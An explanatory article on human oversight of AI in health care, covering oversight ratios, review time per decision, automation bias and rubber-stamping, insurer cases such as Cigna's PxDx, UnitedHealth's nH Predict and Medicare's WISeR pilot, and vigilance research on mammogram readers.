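# Human oversight ratios in AI-assisted care and the problem of rubber-stamping

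## What does it mean for one person to oversee many AI decisions in care?

Human oversight of AI in health care means giving a person, called the reviewer, the job of checking an AI system's output and the power to approve, correct, override or stop it. Hospitals, insurers and online clinics rely on this arrangement when they introduce AI. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them (BMJ Future Health, 2026). The practice is commonly called "human in the loop", a phrase borrowed from engineering. An AI system can produce far more in a day than a reviewer can read with care, so the protection depends on how much work each reviewer has and what they can do about it.

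On a hypothetical but ordinary working day, a primary care physician opens an inbox of 100 items, each with an AI draft attached. Most are replies to patients' messages, some are prescription renewals, and a few are test results with a suggested comment. The first patient asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore knee. The draft answer is yes, at the usual dose, with food. It reads well, but whether it is correct depends on facts outside the message, such as whether the patient takes a blood thinner and what the last kidney test showed. To find those, the physician has to leave the draft and open the chart, with 99 items still to review.

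Patients in the US wrote an average of 0.99 portal messages each in 2020 and 2.5 in 2025, according to a national analysis that the American Organization for Nursing Leadership (AONL) summarizes in *Patient portal messages climb, altering care delivery*. Some health systems have responded with AI tools that draft replies. Columbia University Irving Medical Center in New York turned on the drafting tool in its electronic records system, Epic, organization-wide in December 2024. *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study of 1,542 clinicians there. Replies took 8.6% longer to go out after the launch, but 29.5% less time when a clinician used the draft. Clinicians choose which drafts to use, so the 29.5% reduction may partly reflect easier messages.

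Other uses of AI besides replies now depend on a reviewer too. AI "scribes" listen to a visit and write the clinical note, which the clinician is supposed to read and correct. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* covers their use at five US hospitals, and *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* covers a single European health system. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, describes software that marks possible lung cancers on X-rays and software that warns of sepsis, and calls the clinician "the final filter" for all of these. Insurers have a person sign off on claim reviews that software has sorted, and Utah has a program that allows AI models to refill prescriptions.

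### Three ways to arrange the checking

The inbox is a case of approval before effect, because nothing reaches the patient until the reviewer presses send. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a more demanding version in a study with simulated consultations. Twenty experienced primary care physicians opened each case on a purpose-built screen, where they could edit the proposed message to the patient and decided whether there was enough information to send it. The researchers told them to work as though they would be accountable for the outcome.

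In live supervision, the AI acts on its own while a person watches, ready to step in. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tried this at a Boston clinic, where 100 patients typed their symptoms to Google's AMIE system before an urgent care visit. A physician followed every chat over a shared screen and had orders to interrupt for any of four reasons: a risk that someone would come to harm, serious distress caused by the exchange, potential clinical harm in what the physician read, or a request from the patient to stop. Nobody had to interrupt, which is reassuring about the system but doesn't show how quickly a supervisor would have noticed real trouble. The arrangement also took a lot of physician time, since a physician had to watch every conversation from start to finish.

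In the third arrangement, the AI acts and people later check some or all of what it did. Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists, runs an AI coach for use between sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) reports 352,649 conversations with the coach, of which clinicians later read a subset. A second AI model monitors each conversation as it happens. If it detects a serious safety concern, it pauses the chat and alerts the patient's therapist.

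Reviewers who check AI decisions afterwards can choose which ones to read. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) reports 2,493 exchanges with an AI in a teaching project, more than anyone could have followed in real time, and the overseers skipped most of them. But an error found afterwards has already taken effect. That may hardly matter for a wrong billing code, but a wrong dose can cause harm the same evening. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, similarly says that an audit after the fact may be enough for administrative tasks, but that diagnosis, treatment and anything the system can carry out by itself need stronger controls beforehand.

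Writers on the subject often call the later check "human on the loop", but they use the label loosely. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean that the AI starts an action without prior review and staff look at it later. Scult and colleagues apply it to their whole package, including live alarms. One service can also use several arrangements at once. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that looks for bleeding on head CT scans. Three people with quite different workloads oversee it: a radiologist or emergency doctor reviews its flags and decides on treatment, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a safety officer watches for decline in its performance over time.

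### The oversight ratio

The oversight ratio is the number of AI decisions, or of AI-managed patients or conversations, that one reviewer is responsible for in a stated period. A figure such as "one clinician to 1,000" is close to meaningless without the unit and the period. If it refers to 1,000 patients with high blood pressure, and the AI proposes one dose change per patient each month, the reviewer has 50 decisions a day over 20 working days. A full-time reviewer could spend more than nine minutes on each. If it refers to 1,000 drafted replies a day, the reviewer has less than half a minute for each.

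Brodeur and colleagues' study shows how much the oversight ratio can depend on the period over which it is measured. Each physician oversaw one conversation at a time. But seven physicians shared the 100 conversations between April and November 2025, so the ratio over the whole study was about 14 conversations per physician.

The size of an oversight workload also depends on what counts as a decision. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 staff at a large health system in New York City, where software drafted a reply to every incoming message, including the 80% that got no reply. Counting every draft makes the workload five times as large as counting only answered messages. Staff still had to look at the unused drafts, or at least skip past them.

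Reviews also differ in how much information the reviewer must open. A draft reply about clinic hours can be checked almost on its own, while the ibuprofen reply must be checked against the medication list and a blood test. A visit note can be harder still to check because the evidence is the visit itself. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, points out that omissions are difficult to spot when the reviewer has to recognize what is absent. Someone who sees only the draft can judge little more than whether it is plausible. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* asks institutions to specify who reviews decisions, when, with what information and with what authority to reverse them. Oversight ratios can't be compared without those details.

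### How many seconds each decision gets

Review time per decision is the reviewer's working time divided by the number of decisions. An eight-hour day has 28,800 seconds. The last column below excludes an assumed two hours for breaks and other duties, which is a modest allowance for a clinician who also sees patients.

| Decisions in the day | Seconds each, using all eight hours | Seconds each, using six hours |
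|---|---|---|
| 100 | 288 | 216 |
| 1,000 | 28.8 | 21.6 |
| 5,000 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

NYU Stern reports that in the New York study, clinicians took a median of 331 seconds to reply when they started from an AI draft and 355 seconds when they wrote from scratch. At those speeds, a clinician could write about 87 replies in eight hours with drafts or 81 without, so even the 100-item inbox would take more than a working day. For visit notes, *For the record* gives a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft in simulation, or roughly 107 notes in eight hours with no patients in between. These times include rewriting as well as checking, so a reviewer who only had to say yes or no would go faster. But that reviewer probably still couldn't get through 1,000 items in a day if each required a look at the chart.

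In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants from psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student exam answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. At that pace, one person would check nearly 2,000 decisions in eight hours.

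An average can mislead in the other direction too. If 900 of 1,000 decisions are simple enough to review in ten seconds, the reviewer can spend more than three minutes on each of the remaining 100. But a person or a piece of software has to identify those 100 beforehand.

Physicians are also under pressure to keep review short, because a draft is worth having only if checking it takes less time than doing the work. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), Burdick, a researcher who works on AI for patient messages, relays physicians' estimates that drafts save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. Burdick says that if physicians have to change 75% of the text, they may spend more time than writing the message themselves would take. A physician who opens the chart to verify every draft also loses much of the time saving that justified buying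 the tool.

### What a reviewer needs besides time

Time is one of four conditions that Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen set out in a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, which Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarizes. A clinician's involvement does not amount to meaningful oversight, they argue, unless the clinician has:

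- knowledge of the system
- time to assess its outputs
- authority to challenge its recommendations
- the practical ability to intervene

In the inbox, knowledge would include whether the drafting tool has access to the medication list. A physician who wrongly assumes that it does has no reason to check the list. Authority means being able to reject a draft, or stop using the tool for a whole class of messages, without having to justify it to a manager who is counting replies per hour. The practical ability to intervene is separate, because a physician may have the authority to cancel a renewal but be unable to if the pharmacy received it before the alert arrived. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for health facilities, similarly pairs the last two, saying that the people who oversee a system need both the authority and the technical means to adapt it or switch it off.

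Faas and colleagues use another list of four conditions, from Sterz and others, under which an effective overseer has the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to see that it needs changing, control over their own conduct (they are not exhausted, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly. The first two overlap with the commentary's conditions. The other two concern the reviewer's state. An employer can't supply that by granting permissions, although the length and dullness of the queue will surely affect it. Both lists are arguments about what oversight requires, and neither specifies how much time a reviewer needs for each decision.

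### Automation bias and rubber-stamping

Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. AHRQ connects it especially with time pressure and heavy workload, which are also the usual reasons for bringing in the machine. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice. For example, the physician follows the draft and sends the ibuprofen reply to a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin, a combination that can cause serious bleeding. An omission error is failing to notice or act on a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the software highlights nothing on a head CT, and the radiologist misses a small bleed that an unaided search would have found.

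Rubber-stamping is approving outputs without enough scrutiny to catch an error. A clinician who approves 40 prescription renewals without opening any lab results is rubber-stamping, even if all 40 are fine. Suppose one is for lithium, which calls for regular blood tests, and the patient has had none for two years. The renewal goes through with the others and becomes an escaped error, an AI error that passes review and takes effect. The record still shows that a clinician reviewed it. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* warns against confusing this formal responsibility with effective oversight. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that the human in the loop works more as "symbolic reassurance" than as protection.

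It is hard to tell from a clinic's records whether its reviewers are rubber-stamping AI outputs. The obvious measure is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that, among the 960 notes with editing data, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in their AI-written notes and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across individual physicians. The physician at 1.9% may have had excellent drafts or may have barely read them. Poursoltan and colleagues make the same point about light editing in general. Frequent disagreement is also hard to interpret. They cite a study in which AI models extracted hospital quality measures from patient records, and nearly half of the discrepancies between the AI and the human abstractors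 were the humans' mistakes.

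## What has rubber-stamping looked like in practice?

The best-documented cases of suspected rubber-stamping are those where journalists, courts or campaigners obtained internal records, and several involve health insurers. In many US states, a doctor must review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so the insurer's doctor reviews what the software proposed. The software's proposal is usually a denial, so a doctor who approves it is refusing the patient's claim.

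### Cigna's PxDx

In the fall of 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with persistent bone pain, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". The denial letter carried the signature of Cheryl Dopke, one of Cigna's medical directors. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reviewed internal Cigna documents and found that Dopke had rejected about 60,000 claims in a single month.

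Cigna called the system PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The company listed the diagnoses for which it would pay for each test or procedure. Software compared the codes on a claim with the list and marked the claim for denial if they didn't match. The marked claims went in batches to a medical director, who signed them electronically without opening a patient file. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

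Over two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of work in total. Dopke denied 121,000 in January and February. Even if Dopke had spent all of the roughly 40 working days on these denials, each would have taken under ten seconds on average. That is also too short to open and read a chart, so the case against the review doesn't depend on the 1.2-second figure.

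Cost explains much of this practice. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the list. Staff estimated that this would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. On those figures, a proper review would have cost more than it saved, so the change would save money only if doctors spent almost no time on each claim. Cigna added the test, and it also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled.

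Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, that it was "incorrect" to describe doctors as rejecting claims unexamined, and that the reviews came after treatment, so nobody went without care. It declined to give details. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that PxDx claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that", and defended the system as a cheap way to refuse claims that Cigna was entitled to refuse. Muney may be right about many of those claims. ProPublica has strong evidence that they got little review, but it doesn't establish how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong.

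Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. Cigna replied that the lawsuits rested on "a fundamental misunderstanding" of PxDx, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the judge let part of the case proceed but dismissed the named plaintiffs' claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend. The judge also accepted that three plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

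By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed a timetable through March 2027 for arguing whether the suit can go ahead as a class action. The court had set trial for November 30, 2027. A parallel suit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

PxDx was a rule-matching program that looked up pairs of codes and could not take van Terheyden's bone pain into account. The case is therefore evidence of how batch approval affects review, but it is little evidence of how modern AI behaves.

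### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

nH Predict makes forecasts. It draws on the records of similar patients to estimate, among other things, how long someone will stay in a skilled nursing facility, where people get daily nursing or rehabilitation after leaving the hospital. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, uses it for members of Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide Medicare benefits. In November 2023 patients and families sued, alleging that the company used the tool in place of physicians to deny coverage.

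UnitedHealth Group denies this. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes two layers of staff. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve a stay but not deny one. They pass doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria "without relying on nH Predict".

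But the coordinators do use the tool to help decide when to check whether a patient still needs to be there. So even by the company's account, the forecast can affect when ending coverage is considered, although the coordinator makes the final decision on the schedule. How much that matters depends on how independently the physician then reviews the file. The staff numbers aren't enough to judge that without the number of cases each physician decided.

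The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarizes a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the tool nH Predict in 2019. One would expect this rise if physicians were signing off on the tool's forecasts, but stricter physicians could also have caused it, since the contractor and the tool arrived at the same time. Post-acute care also includes rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals, where UnitedHealth says naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict. The denial rate also doesn't measure how long physicians spent on each case.

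In February 2025 the trial judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but kept those based on contract. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the remaining question is whether they did. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) measures part of the loss as an overpayment, because members paid for insurance with human review and allegedly got something worth less.

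Rubber-stamping at naviHealth is still an allegation, but better evidence may be coming. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether its designers meant nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, on the pay and performance reviews of care coordinators and medical directors, and on the work of its internal AI review board. In the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), Magistrate Judge Elkins gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to request class-action status and expects the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

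### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has seldom required prior authorization, meaning approval before a doctor treats someone. Since January 1, 2026, a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) has required it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington for procedures that the government suspects doctors overuse, such as steroid injections in the spine. Six technology companies handle the requests, and the government invited them to use AI.

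The *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, states that a licensed clinician must review every refusal. The clinician works on the technology company's side, and when a refusal stands, the company receives a share of what Medicare would have spent. HFMA, an association for health care finance staff, reports that the American Hospital Association puts that share at 10% to 20% and calls this a "perverse incentive". At a 15% share, refusing a procedure that costs Medicare $5,000 earns the company $750 before any adjustments, while approving it earns nothing.

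CMS has some rules that give companies a reason to avoid refusals that are likely to be overturned. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and the company bears the cost of each new review but gets at most one payment per patient for a given service. It loses that payment if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions and pays less to companies that score badly on accuracy and speed. But the appeal penalty works only when someone appeals, and Cigna expected just 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. If WISeR patients appealed at the same rate, a company would keep its payment for at least 95 of every 100 wrong refusals, unless a resubmission or an audit caught them.

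It isn't entirely clear who makes the final decision. Some doctors skip the request and send in the bill. The technology company then reviews the claim, and Medicare's regional contractor pays or denies it "based on the model participant's decision", according to a Congressional Record passage reproduced by congress.wiki (2026). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded in May that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies. But an unnamed engineer told Think Global Health that CMS employees make the final determinations and that the AI plays little or no part. One anonymous source is weak evidence against the auditors' reading, but it is a reason not to treat the pilot as a clean test of AI.

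Most of what has come out since January concerns delay. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients described the trial as "horrendous" and full of red tape. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for the trial's records. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of them, including reports of patient harm.

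In letters from a later batch, CMS confronted four of the six companies. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days when the limit was three, and that Arizona's had sent no decision letters at all. The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start. These are administrative failures, and a backlog doesn't suggest that reviewers were approving too fast. CMS's letter to Virtix Health, the contractor in Washington, is more relevant to rubber-stamping because it raised "denial patterns" that made the agency doubt whether the company was following its guidance.

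EFF found that two companies had refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix had refused more than it approved. Those refusals could reflect careless review, or they could be correct, since CMS chose these procedures because it thought them wasteful. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarizes a *JAMA* study by Neprash and Barnett. In the pilot's first six months, use of spinal steroid injections in the six states fell by about 15% relative to other states, and use of the other targeted services fell by about 20%. The pilot evidently changes what doctors do, but the study can't distinguish patients who were better off without the procedure from those who needed it.

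Figures from Texas are evidence against rubber-stamping. AASM, a sleep medicine society, reports that 62% of requests there were approved at first and 84% after human review. It takes the numbers from EFF's lawsuit, which cites a *Washington Post* analysis. If these third-hand figures are right, reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that had failed at the first stage, which they could not have done by merely signing off on the first result. Some of these reversals may be due to extra paperwork from the doctor rather than closer reading.

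The pilot's future is uncertain. The Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a repeal, but the stopgap law that funds the pilot expires on December 11, 2026.

### Why a 99% approval rate proves so little

An approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is catching errors. Suppose a clinic announces that its reviewer approves 99% of the AI's outputs, rejecting ten out of 1,000. The AI may have made ten errors and the reviewer caught them all, or it may have made 60, of which the reviewer caught ten and 50 reached patients. A reviewer who rejected ten outputs at random would have the same approval rate.

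The override rate, here 1%, mixes three quantities:

override rate = (e × c) + ((1 − e) × f)

Here e is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, c is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, and f is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. In the first story, e is 1% and c is 100%. In the second, e is 6% and c is about 17%. The clinic has published one number, which isn't enough to determine all three.

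Other facts can separate the careful reviewer of an excellent AI from the careless one:

| Evidence | Careful reviewer, excellent AI | Careless reviewer | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Enough to read what the decision depends on | A few seconds, even for hard cases | A screen can stay open while nobody reads it |
| Records opened | Opens the chart when the answer depends on it | Rarely opens it | Opening a record isn't the same as reading it |
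| Override rate on cases known to be wrong | High | Low | Test cases may be easier than real errors |
| Reversal on appeal | Few reversals | More reversals, if patients appeal | Those who appeal are not typical |

The first two kinds of evidence are useful for showing that no real review took place, but they are weak proof that one did. They were enough for PxDx because a doctor can't assess medical necessity in 1.2 seconds without opening the file. They would be less decisive for something as quick to check as a draft reply about clinic hours.

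The most direct test uses cases known to be wrong, because they measure c by itself. An employer can create them by adding seeded errors (deliberate mistakes) to the queue. This also exposes a reviewer who approves everything while the AI happens to be right, a habit that does no harm until the AI starts making mistakes.

Appeal figures are the easiest to get and perhaps the easiest to misread. Suppose patients appeal 50 of 1,000 denials and win 40. If those appeals were decided correctly, 40 denials were wrong, ten were right, and the other 950 are unknown, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 4% to 99%. The 80% success rate on appeal can't be applied to all the denials, because patients with strong cases, or with doctors willing to fight for them, are probably more likely to appeal. An appeal may also succeed because the doctor sent in a new document, in which case the first reviewer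 may have been right given the information available.

A low number of appeals is also weak evidence that denials were correct. Former Cigna employees told ProPublica that many patients will pay a bill of a few hundred dollars to avoid the trouble of an appeal. Van Terheyden did appeal, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because there was no earlier record of a vitamin D deficiency, the condition the blood test was meant to detect. About seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

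The problem is worse in clinical work because a wrong output often gives the patient nothing to appeal. Patients get a letter when an insurer refuses a claim, but they have no reason to contest a mistaken reply about ibuprofen that sounds confident.

In a June 2026 letter, members of Congress asked CMS for WISeR's appeal and overturn rates and for the share of refused requests that Medicare eventually pays (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). The share eventually paid would be more useful because it also covers patients whose doctors resubmitted the request instead of appealing, though it would still leave out everyone who gave up.

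## Why do people stop noticing the errors of a machine that is usually right?

Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, which was too little time to find an error. But reviewers with plenty of time also miss errors, and they tend to miss a larger share when errors are rare. Psychologists have studied the problem since the Second World War, mostly with radar operators, pilots and people who read X-rays. The three main causes are that people are bad at spotting rare events, they come to trust a machine that keeps being right, and a careful check often takes more time and effort than they think it is worth.

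AHRQ uses "vigilance decrement" for the carelessness that a reliable AI induces, which conflates tired attention with trust in the machine. The distinction is useful because a rest break may restore attention, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to distrust the machine.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on shift. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then studied the problem by having Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report each time it jumped two positions instead of one. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) recount that the observers' performance dropped after half an hour and that Mackworth's team recommended shifts of no more than 30 minutes for such work. This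 decline in detection over time is called the vigilance decrement.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes vigilance tasks, where signals are brief, from search tasks, where people look at an image for as long as they like. Mackworth's signal was over in a moment, so anyone whose mind had wandered missed it. Most review of AI outputs is closer to search, because a draft reply stays on the screen until the reviewer deals with it, although live supervision of a chat has elements of both.

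People searching images also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for a target that was present in 50%, 10% or 1% of images. The share of targets missed rose from 7% to 16% to 30%, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, which also lists several replications.

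If the same miss rates applied to AI errors, a reviewer would miss a larger share of a more accurate AI's errors, but fewer errors would get through. With 500 errors in 1,000 outputs, a reviewer who missed 7% would let 35 through. With ten errors in 1,000, a reviewer who missed 30% would let three through. The prevalence effect alone is therefore no reason to avoid a more accurate AI. However, a reviewer who caught 93% of errors in a test full of them may catch a smaller share at work.

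Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether experts miss more cancers when cancers are rare. They added 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a large academic hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so that cancers still made up only about 1% of what the radiologists read. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory, so those seven were visible.

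The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Readers in the laboratory knew they were in a study and that no patient was waiting. Evans and colleagues answer that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, and that this would have reduced the difference they found. They add that nobody can run the ideal experiment, because a clinic where half of all screening mammograms show cancer would be obviously fake, and a laboratory version at 1% prevalence would need thousands of normal cases.

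### How rarity moves the threshold

A reviewer can miss more errors without getting worse at recognizing them if an output has to look more suspicious before the reviewer calls it wrong. Signal detection theory, the usual framework for such tasks, treats this threshold separately from the ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones.

Suppose a physician gives every draft reply a suspicion score, without necessarily being aware of it. Correct drafts score 40 on average and wrong drafts score 60. Both vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so they overlap. Some correct drafts look odd, and some wrong ones look fine. The physician flags every draft above a certain threshold. For 1,000 drafts, ten of them wrong, the outcomes are:

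| Threshold | Wrong drafts caught, of 10 | Correct drafts flagged, of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 8 | about 157 |
| 60 | 5 | about 23 |
| 73 | about 1 | fewer than 1 |

At a threshold of 50, about 19 of every 20 flags are false alarms. That is discouraging, and most people would respond by raising their threshold. Moving it to 60 removes over 130 false alarms but lets through about three more errors. The physician now misses half the errors instead of a sixth, even though the scores, and so the ability to tell good drafts from bad, haven't changed.

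If half the drafts had been wrong, a threshold of 50 would have produced far more true alarms than false ones, and there would have been no reason to move it. With only ten errors in 1,000, a physician who wanted to be right as often as possible would raise it to 73 and catch one error in ten. Keeping it at 50 makes sense only for someone who considers a missed error about 99 times as bad as a false alarm. For ibuprofen and warfarin, a missed error quite likely is that much worse, since it can cause a serious bleed, while a false alarm takes a few minutes.

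Evans and colleagues attribute the prevalence effect in mammogram reading mainly to a shift in threshold. They cite laboratory work by David Gur and colleagues, who found that changing the prevalence of disease did not change readers' overall ability to tell diseased cases from healthy ones. If only the threshold shifts, false alarms should fall as misses rise. In the clinic they fell from 27% to 20%, although the difference was not statistically significant. On the standard assumptions, however, a threshold shift big enough to raise misses from 12% to 30% would have cut false alarms to about 10%. The gap may be partly chance, since there were only 50 healthy cases, but other causes may also have contributed, such as readers in a busy clinic giving up the search sooner.

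Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe Wolfe's "multiple-decision model", in which searchers have one threshold for calling something a target and another for giving up the search. Both thresholds shift when targets are rare. A physician looking through a chart for a reason not to recommend ibuprofen also has to decide when to stop looking. If the last 200 charts contained no such reason, the physician will probably stop soon.

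Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff proposed a more mundane explanation, that people who nearly always press the "no target" key sometimes press it before they can stop themselves. A reviewer who has pressed "approve" 300 times in a row could well do the same. If so, the reviewer would notice some of the missed errors a second too late, and could fix them with a button to recall the message.

### The mammograms that attention did not fail

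The vigilance decrement has been a textbook finding for decades, but nearly all the evidence for it comes from laboratories, and the largest test in real work did not find it.

In England two specialists read every screening mammogram, usually in batches. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, reasoned that two readers who work through a batch in the same order will tire together and perform worst on the same women's mammograms. To prevent this, they had software reverse the order for one reader in a random half of the batches. The trial included 1,194,147 women, 360 readers and 46 screening centers. The pairs found cancer in 0.88% of women with the reversed order and 0.87% with the same order, a difference well within chance.

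The reversal failed to help because there was no decline to correct. Individual readers had practically the same odds of detecting a cancer in the 40th case as in the first. But they called back 6.4% of women for further tests at the start of a batch and only 4.6% by the 40th case. They were raising their threshold as they went along, without missing more cancers. This can happen when the threshold starts very low, because the cases readers stop flagging have the faintest signs, and few of those are cancer.

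The share of cancers detected didn't fall in longer sessions either. The batches may have been too short to show a decrement, since the median batch had 35 cases and 40 cases take 20 to 30 minutes, while the decrement in laboratories is usually complete after 25 to 35 minutes. In a 2024 paper, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the same data to follow readers through as many as 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, which meant over two hours of reading for most of them. They also counted cancers found in the three years after screening to measure what readers had missed. As the sessions went on, readers sped up from about 74 seconds per case to 55 and called back fewer healthy women.

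A Norwegian study of 610,104 women, however, found a small decline in cancer detection. Over the first 100 cases in a sitting, detection fell by 0.2 cancers per 1,000 women, or about 5%, and recalls of healthy women fell by about ten per 1,000. The data don't rule out that radiologists put off the difficult cases. If the decline is real, a rising threshold for recall could explain both countries' results, provided Norwegian radiologists started from a point where raising it meant missing more cancers.

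These studies make fatigue an unconvincing excuse for a trained reviewer working through a batch of 40. Mammogram readers set their own pace, choose when to rest and look at each image for as long as they need, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think all of this helps. Pace may be especially important. They cite a study of 22 airport baggage screeners in which detection declined over time only when the images came quickly.

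The English readers also get training and feedback that hardly anyone checking AI drafts gets. They must read at least 5,000 cases a year, take an annual test on known cases, and review cancers that appeared between screenings. The trial also tested only the effect of time. Cancer was equally rare throughout, so the results don't contradict the prevalence effect, and no machine was suggesting answers for the readers to trust.

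### How trust builds up

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to handle the abnormal cases. A commentary with the same title, *Ironies of automation* (2020), explains that someone who must take over when the machine fails needs more skill than an ordinary operator. People gain that skill by doing the work and seeing the results, which the machine now prevents. The operator also needs to know the current state of the process, which takes time to absorb. In the inbox, the physician who would have opened the chart to write the ibuprofen reply now sees a drafted answer without having opened the chart.

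Bainbridge cited Mackworth for the claim that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a source on which very little happens. Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) described an experiment in which boredom was clearly not the explanation for lapses in monitoring. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some, the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, through four 30-minute sessions. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

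After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than people with the changeable one. People seem to settle on an opinion of a machine whose behavior never changes and stop watching it, whereas a drop in performance every ten minutes prompts them to keep watching.

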